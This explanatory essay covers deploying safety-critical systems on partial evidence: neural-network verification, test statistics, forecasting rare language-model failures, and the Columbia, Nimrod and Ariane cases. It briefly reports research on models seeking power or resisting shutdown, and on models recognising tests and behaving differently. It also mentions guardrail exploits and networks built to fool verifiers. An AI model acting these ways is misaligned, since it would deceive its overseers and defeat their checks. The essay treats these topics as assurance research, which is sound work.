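# Deciding whether to deploy a system when its safety evidence is incomplete

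## What makes safety evidence partial?

Before people can use a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, a reactor's protection system or a driverless car, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. They base that decision on safety evidence such as mathematical proofs, test results and the judgement of specialists. This evidence is almost always partial, because the system can meet far more situations than anyone can check. The problem is worse for companies that release AI models, since a user can type anything into a language model.

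A system's *input space* is the set of all situations or inputs it could receive. A small example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined an early prototype made of 45 small neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Dividing each number's range into 250 steps gives nearly a trillion combinations, with infinitely many more in between.

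A *safety property* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as a conditional statement that if the input x is in a set X, then the output f(x) is in a set Y.

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

For ACAS Xu, X might be every encounter in which the other aircraft is straight ahead, and Y every advisory except "clear of conflict".

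A *test* runs the system on chosen inputs and checks whether each output lies in Y. A *proof* covers every input in X at once. One common method passes the whole set X through the network layer by layer, computing at each layer a range that must contain every possible value. If the final range fits inside Y, the property holds for all of X, including inputs nobody has tried. *Expert judgement* is the opinion of people who know the field, and it is used for questions that tests and proofs don't cover. For instance, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists expert consultation among the evidence a developer might offer on where to set the threshold for dangerous AI abilities.

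The *verified region* is the part of the input space for which someone has proved a stated property. The rest is the *unverified region*, which includes inputs that are undecided, untested or known to fail. *Coverage* is the share of the input space, or of expected use, that the evidence reaches. A coverage figure should specify which, because the two can differ enormously. The most capable AI models have almost no verified region. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current methods of formal proof cannot give strong assurances about how such models behave.

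### Holds, violated, undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property, and it returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "holds". A *complete* verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. Many tools give up completeness for speed. They compute output ranges that are wider than necessary, so a range can extend outside the allowed set even though no actual output does.

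When Katz and colleagues checked properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some held, some failed, and some checks ran out of time. One property, about how the networks score "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow, held on 41 networks, and the check ran out of time on 4. A related property failed on 35 networks. For another, which forbids strong turns when the two aircraft are far apart in height, the check ran out of time on the only network they tried.

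An "undecided" result reflects the verifier and its time limit, and is weak evidence about the system either way. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports when such results occurred for a group of verifiers with a 900-second limit. More than half were timeouts, but almost a third came in the first seconds, which suggests that many tools simply rejected the problem. A timeout can sometimes be resolved by splitting the problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a procedure that splits the input variable with the widest range at its midpoint and tries each half again with more time. If every piece is proved, the property holds for the whole input region.

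A verdict of "violated" also doesn't show how many inputs fail. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never fall below zero. The input (1, 0) produces −5, which is enough for a verdict of "violated" even if every other input passes. In the paper's count over a grid of 10,201 inputs, 8,951 fail, or 87.7%. That percentage is a share of the input space, and it would equal the chance of failure in use only if all inputs came up equally often, which is unlikely.

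### Four gaps

Evidence can fall short in four different ways. A driverless car can serve as the example for each:

1. The evidence does not cover some inputs. (Nobody tested the car in snow.)
2. The developers checked the wrong property, or one that is too narrow. (They proved that the car stays in its lane, which does not help a pedestrian standing in the lane.)
3. They checked a model of the system instead of the deployed system. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the car's computer rounds.)
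4. Conditions changed after the check. (Other driverless cars now share the road.)

The most familiar gap is inputs that the tests don't cover, and it can be surprisingly large. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in a group of AI benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) by the risk categories relevant to the European Union's AI Act, and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or the ability to do AI research.

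A wrong property can raise a false alarm or let a real fault pass. The ACAS Xu property that failed on 35 networks raised a false alarm. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory against a distant, slow aircraft, but the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers later judged the resulting behaviour acceptable. Missing a fault is worse, because nothing draws attention to it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote together with machine-checked proofs, lists "a correct proof of a wrong specification" as a remaining risk. The only defence it offers is for a human to read the specification carefully.

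A deployed system can behave differently from the model it implements, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of a sum can change its result. In a standard 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses such differences to build networks that behave properly in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware or software. None of the verifiers tested detected the fault. An attacker has to plant a fault like that, but the paper also cites a demonstration in which reordering the operations was enough to produce misclassified inputs.

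A proof can be strong evidence about the code it covers and still miss bugs elsewhere in a program. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes using an AI agent to test lean-zip, a file-compression library that other AI agents had written and proved correct. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. About 105 million automated test runs found no memory faults in the library's own code, but they did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. A crafted 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, for which nobody had written any theorems. The other bug was a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that every Lean proof assumes is correct.

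Safety evidence gathered before deployment is partial, however careful the assessment, because conditions can change afterward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI system assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users. The world can also change while the system stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, a fault that may appear only in real use.

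Covering more inputs closes only the first of these gaps. Even if a developer proves the property for every input, the proof applies only to that property, that model, and the original conditions.

### Danger not found and danger shown to be absent

One failing input is enough to refute a safety property, but passing inputs cannot prove it unless the tests cover every possible input. Katz and colleagues note that an earlier effort to certify ACAS Xu ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which was still not enough to show that the networks contained no faulty behaviour. To claim that a system is free of danger, and not only that a search found none, evaluators need a proof, or at least an argument about what the search would have missed. Passing tests are still evidence, and statistical methods can estimate how strong it is, given assumptions about how the testers chose the inputs.

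Casper and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is a lower bound on the worst the model can do, so assessments tend to underestimate the risk. They judge that current tests cannot yet rule out any given harmful ability or behaviour in an AI model. In AI companies' safety policies, *ruling out* means showing, with stated confidence, that a model is below a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. Several developers now report that they can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. These reports are concerning because they mean the developers no longer have enough evidence of safety, but they don't establish that the models can help make a weapon, as people often assume.

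### A controller with 100 cells

Suppose engineers divide a controller's input space into 100 cells. A verifier proves the safety property in 97 of them and returns "undecided" for the other 3. The developer announces that the controller is 97% verified, but that figure alone doesn't establish how risky the controller is.

The percentage of cells proved doesn't measure how complete the safety evidence is, because it depends on how the cells are drawn. Splitting each of the 97 proved cells into ten would raise the percentage from 97% to 99.7% (970 of 973) without adding any evidence about the controller.

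Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give a formula that asks for the right quantities. Write Opᵢ for the share of use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ for the probability that the system fails on an input from that cell. The overall probability of failure is the sum over all cells:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

In the 97 proved cells λᵢ is zero, so only the terms for the three undecided cells remain. The cautious choice is to assume the worst and set λᵢ to 1 in those three, as Dong and colleagues do for cells where their data contain conflicting correct answers. The risk is then at most the share of use that falls in the undecided cells. If the controller handles inputs at a steady rate, that is the share of operating time it spends in them.

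| Who or what picks the inputs | Share of use in the 3 undecided cells | Failure rate if every input there fails | Failure rate if 1 in 100 inputs there fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, cells rarely visited | 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ordinary use, cells often visited | 20% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |
| An adversary | up to 100% | every time | every time, once the adversary has found a failing input |

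All three rows describe the same controller with the same "97%", but the risk differs by a factor of 40 between the first two. The averages don't matter in the last row, because an adversary's inputs are not a sample of ordinary use. Many attacks on AI models succeed. Casper and colleagues cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 deployed AI systems.

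The calculation also relies on estimates of the shares of use, which usually come from collected data. Dong and colleagues admit that such data may misrepresent real operation, since developers tend to gather training examples in balanced amounts across categories. The zeros in the 97 proved cells hold only for the property that the engineers wrote down and the version of the controller that the verifier analysed.

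### The available decisions

The developer of this controller has six options, and can combine several of them.

The simplest option is to deploy the system as it is and accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safeguards. That may be reasonable if the undecided cells take up 0.5% of operation, nobody is attacking the system and a failure would do little harm. It looks reckless if they take up 20%, or if the system carries passengers.

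The developer can instead restrict the controller to an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions (speed, weather, location) in which the system is to work, and define it to exclude the three cells. This is easy if they all lie above a certain speed but awkward if they are scattered. Or the developer can keep the conditions unchanged and add a *fallback*, a simpler system or action with its own separate assurance. A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the controller is still within its permitted conditions, and the fallback takes over when it is not. Marzari and colleagues suggest a similar approach for inputs already known to cause failures, in which engineers use a list of those inputs to build a shield that blocks the unsafe actions.

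Gathering more evidence means either splitting the three cells and running the verifier for longer, or testing heavily inside them. This takes time, and the result may again be "undecided".

In a *staged release*, the developer deploys to a small or restricted group first and widens access only if agreed conditions are met. Casper and colleagues compare field tests of AI systems to drug trials, which start small and controlled and expand gradually to uncover side effects. Staging can expose faults that further proofs would not, such as a violation of a property nobody thought to write down, but the first users encounter those faults.

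Finally, the developer can withhold the system. This doesn't require proof of danger if the developer uses a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. As Buhl and colleagues describe this approach, the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't. Withholding is then the default, and each of the other five decisions needs an argument.

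## How much can clean tests and partial proofs establish?

One way to deal with the controller's three undecided cells is to test heavily inside them. Suppose the engineers run 1,000 trials there and see no failures. That is evidence that failures are rare in those cells, and a short calculation shows how strong the evidence is.

### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails on a single trial. If p is the same on every trial, and the trials are independent (the result of one has no bearing on the next), the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. At some value of p, the chance of a clean run is only 5%:

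(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For example, 1,000 clean trials give a bound of 0.003. If all 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu had been clean, they would have supported a bound of 2 in a million per simulated encounter. Making the bound ten times lower requires ten times as many clean trials.

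The "95%" means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. That probability also depends on what the assessor believed before the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

### Failures too rare to test for

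When failures are rare, the number of clean tests needed can become impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

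Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and so fail the test 95% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also allowed for some deaths, and calculated that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than people. A fleet that really is 20% safer would still have only an even chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars. Common harms take far fewer miles to test. A fleet needs 3.9 million clean miles to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million for the rate of reported crashes.

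Aerospace researchers had made the same argument in two 1993 papers. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained on a mailing list that the RAND study mentions neither. The first of the two papers, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, was written by Butler and Finelli at NASA. It considers a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

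Engineers can also fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, a technique called reliability growth modelling, but this can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the faults that remain longest are the ones that rarely cause failures, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running time.

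The other paper, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reaches the limit from a different direction. Their observer starts in complete ignorance of the failure rate and watches the software run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours require observing a billion first. A requirement this strict can be reasonable. Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

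Other evidence helps less than one would hope. If we again start from ignorance, a development method that has succeeded on all n of a company's past projects has a probability of only (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next, which is 92% after ten successes. In experiments, having separate teams write versions of the same software and letting the versions vote improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

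Both papers leave room for testing to support some demanding claims. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in use but can be tested at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. By then, faster computers had made far longer simulated tests practical, and the doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marks each output right or wrong could be trusted.

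### Adding what was known before the test

When testing alone can't support the claim, Bayesian inference is the standard way to add other support. The assessor describes their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and updates it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution over failure rates as low as one in a billion.

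*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have developed since 2011, asks for less. The assessor commits to a single statement, such as "I have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leads to the least favourable conclusion. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is below p, and the tests were clean. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' theorem then gives

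confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for the number of clean trials gives, very nearly,

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question, setting ε at a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers and p at the human rate. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet ε needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who is 50% confident needs 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure, and one who is 95% confident needs none, so the saving comes entirely from the prior.

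The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a backup subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They would start with the fraction of similar systems, similarly proved free of safety faults, that turned out to be free of them. That is the right place to start, but the data may not exist. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, θ is an expert's opinion, though the formula at least makes that opinion explicit so that others can challenge it.

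The method also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that miles are independent of each other. It cannot support any claim stricter than ε, however long the test. Once failures occur, it can require many more miles than RAND's approach. With 43 deaths observed, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that the system is 20% better than human drivers, while RAND's approach requires 5 billion.

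### One bound for the proof and the tests

The controller has a proof for 97 cells and clean tests in the other three, and a simple bound combines the two. Let q be the share of use that falls in the unverified region, b the bound on the failure probability there, and d the probability that the proof does not apply to the deployed system.

If the proof does apply, the controller can fail only in the unverified region, which contributes at most q × b. If it doesn't, the cautious assumption is that the controller always fails, which contributes at most d. Therefore

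failure probability ≤ qb + d

Suppose the three cells account for 3% of use, so q = 0.03. The 1,000 clean trials give b ≈ 0.003. Suppose also that the engineers estimate a 1% chance that the proof doesn't apply.

| Change to the evidence | qb | d | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00009 | 0.01 | 0.01009 |
| Ten times as many clean trials | 0.000009 | 0.01 | 0.010009 |
| Half the doubt about the proof | 0.00009 | 0.005 | 0.00509 |

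Doubt about the proof makes up 99% of the bound. Another 9,000 trials in the undecided cells would be almost a complete waste, while a second look at the specification, or at how the computer rounds its numbers, could cut the total by half. (Since b is a 95% bound, the total holds with that confidence and not with certainty.)

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a close parallel from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger on a new model, knowing nothing else, accepts a risk of up to

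0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

That is ten thousand times the certified figure. He proposes a "backup claim", a weaker bound that would hold even if the main argument were wrong. A backup claim of 10⁻⁴ would reduce the passenger's risk to about 10⁻⁵.

The same remedy works for the controller. Counting d in full is very pessimistic, because the system may be perfectly good even if its proof is flawed. If the engineers run another 1,000 trials, this time across ordinary use as a whole, and see no failures, the bound of 0.003 holds whether or not the proof applies. The second term shrinks from d to 0.003 × d, or 0.00003, and the total falls to 0.00012, although it now relies on two 95% bounds. Testing is therefore useful even in the region the proof already covers, and here it makes the total bound about eighty times smaller.

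The number d is the least certain in the calculation, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that anyone could assign it well. Unlike a failure rate, d applies to every copy of the controller at once, because all the copies share the same proof. A d of 1% means a 1% chance that the proof covers none of them, not that one in a hundred misbehaves.

### Where the statistics break

All these formulas assume that the tests resemble actual use, and that assumption most commonly fails when conditions change. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to support the claim above. Its maker now wants to operate it in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further miles are needed. At 99% confidence, the company needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80%, about 170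 million, which is more than the first city required. The same arithmetic applies to a new software version, so a developer who updates the system often may never finish the required testing before the next update.

Dependent trials are harder to notice. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) list reasons why failures cluster. Inputs usually change gradually, so a system that enters a bad part of the input space tends to stay there for a while, and one failure can corrupt the software's memory and cause the next. Suppose 1,000 failure-free test miles consist of ten drives, and whatever happens in the first mile of a drive happens in all of it. The test then contains ten independent trials, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, rather than the 0.3% that the rule of three would give for 1,000 miles. Salako and Zhao also find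 cases in which a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This happens because strongly linked trials would also produce a long clean run, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such links.

The records can also be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, look at a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. A needless intervention and a missed danger are both failures, but a log may record that a failure occurred without recording which kind. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Some failures are also hard to label. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

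An adversary undermines these statistics more than any of the problems above. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes the system fail. A test of 1,000 random inputs will miss the fault 90% of the time. An attacker who can try 30,000 random inputs will find it 95% of the time, and can then push both q and b up to 1, which makes the combined bound useless. The model itself can also make test results an unreliable guide to its behaviour in use, if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

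The last problem concerns the verdict. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, study a common rule in manufacturing, where a buyer approves a process if its estimated capability (a score for how comfortably the parts stay within tolerance) is at least 1.33. Write C for the true score, C₀ for the threshold, n for the number of parts measured, and σ for the spread of the estimate before dividing by √n. The probability of approval is approximately

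Φ(√n (C − C₀)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If C equals C₀, this is Φ(0), or one half, whatever n is. More data narrows the band of scores in which the verdict is unstable, at a rate of 1/√n, but it never helps a process that sits on the line. With 30 parts, a process whose true score is 1.25 would still win approval about a third of the time.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, add that a small error in the score can mean a large error in the estimated risk. Near a score of 1.33, their formula implies that a 1% error in the measured spread changes the estimated defect rate by about 17%. They recommend approving a process only if a lower confidence bound on its score clears the threshold. A process whose true score is exactly at the threshold then passes about 5% of the time instead of half,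 but more good processes fail. Zero-failure tests also reject good systems. A rule that requires 300 trials without a failure, to show a failure rate below 1%, rejects half of all systems whose true rate is 0.23%, about a quarter of the limit.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Language models handle far more queries in use than in testing. A clean test of 1,000 queries bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, which at a billion queries a day still allows three million failures daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

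A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts that for many distributions the points will lie near a straight line.
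4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment. For 100,000 queries, that is the top 1 in 100,000.

To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict results for as many as 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 when forecasting total risk. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because that takes little compute. They compared the forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

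| What they forecast | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. That is large, but the method still clearly beats the bell curve. It is also less likely to make a system look safer than it is, because it underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, and 86% were within a factor of ten. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and checked them for the key word, the average error was only 0.17.

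The third row of the table matters most for a developer with a huge number of users. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found high total risk in their data even where every individual query was unlikely to elicit one.

They also forecast whether instructions from a business customer might lead a model to seek power or resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But developers would need a forecast when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above one half, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The test also used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may differ from what it does with real tools.

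The forecasts have the same weak points as the rule of three. Test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments didn't test a change in conditions, and the simulated attackers never adjusted their queries in response to the model's answers. A line fitted to ten points also varies a good deal with which queries happen to be sampled. The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over to billions of queries, because the line has to extend only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But a billion queries is a million times as many as 1,000, and a bend in the line anywhere in that range would make the forecast wrong.

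## What happened when partial assurance was taken for full assurance?

Partial evidence is most dangerous when the people relying on it forget that it is partial. Engineers made this mistake with a damage model for the space shuttle Columbia, a safety case for a British military aircraft, and reused software on the first Ariane 5 rocket. All three vehicles broke up or burned in flight. People can make a similar mistake with proofs about neural networks, because the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

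### Columbia, 2003

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and struck its left wing. The mission had 16 days to run, so engineers had time to work out whether the impact had damaged the heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reconstructed their analysis in its August 2003 report.

The engineers used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside:

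p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed towards the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and τ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had calibrated the equation by hitting single tiles with small pieces of ice and foam. Within the range of those tests, Crater predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers regarded it as conservative. They never tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle.

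| Quantity | Range in which Crater had support | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |

Speed, density and shape were all in range, but size was not. The equation gives a depth for any size. For debris of a given shape, the predicted depth grows in proportion to d, and no test had shown whether that holds for a block 400 times larger than anything in the calibration data.

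Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in the tests and did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The layer was a sound physical reason for doubt, although nobody had measured how much it would help against such a large block. But the engineers had seen Crater overestimate damage only from small debris, and they assumed it would do the same for large debris.

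The analysts did something similar with the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. A second algorithm, calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice less than an inch wide, predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the analysts judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this step, but nobody did any other analysis of the panels.

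The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam. According to CAIB, nobody ever fully presented the assumptions and uncertainties to the managers in charge of the mission. Some senior managers had decided on the second day, before any analysis began, that the strike posed no safety problem. NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers ultimately declined to seek them.

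The managers also had a flight record to rely on. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, summarised the case for flying after an earlier foam loss as no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights. By the rule of three, 112 flights without such damage give a 95% upper bound of 2.7% on its probability per flight, which is a very high risk for a crewed vehicle. Even that bound is too low for a large block of foam hitting a wing, since most of those flights did not test that. On the sixth day of the mission, Ham wrote, "Rationale was lousy then and still is", though her concern was mostly whether the next shuttle could launch on time.

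Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing everyone aboard. The board's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, gives the physical cause as a breach in the front edge of the left wing, where the foam had hit.

CAIB describes Crater's precision outside the validated limits as "unknown", so its result justified neither alarm nor reassurance. The engineers still needed to find out where the foam had hit and what it had done, and the obvious way to start was with the pictures they had asked for.

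### Nimrod XV230, 2006

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had most probably collected in a bay beside the wing and touched a very hot air duct. The crew could not reach the fire, the bay had no suppression system, and all 14 people on board died.

Much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concerns the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Their task was to identify, assess and reduce the hazards that could destroy the aircraft. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

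The safety case covered far less than its size suggested. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. For many of the open hazards, the documents only vaguely recommended further work.

Even so, all three organisations treated the job as finished. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and, according to the review, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the BAE reports. The ministry's team also signed off, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that the sign-off took place during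 a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had contributed to the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

A belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years lay behind all this. But the aircraft had changed during that time. Its makers fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The review found that the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling. By 2004, the Nimrod had flown with that combination of parts for about 15 years, and the RAF had been flying it harder since the late 1990s. The fleet also had a history of fuel leaks. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The review says this should have been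 a "wake up call".

A figure like 40% is shocking, but it doesn't measure risk, and neither does the controller's 97%. A safety case with only 1% of its hazards open would have been just as deadly if H73 had been one of them.

Anyone reading the document correctly would have treated every open hazard as live. Somebody had to finish the assessment and fix what it found, or accept the residual risk by name and in writing. For H73, that meant looking at a bay where fuel could reach a duct at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave later blamed the habit of setting out to argue that an aircraft is safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", and agreed with two safety researchers at the University of York that such a document should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe.

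### Ariane 501, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew for about 40 seconds on 4 June 1996 before it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to one number that was too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

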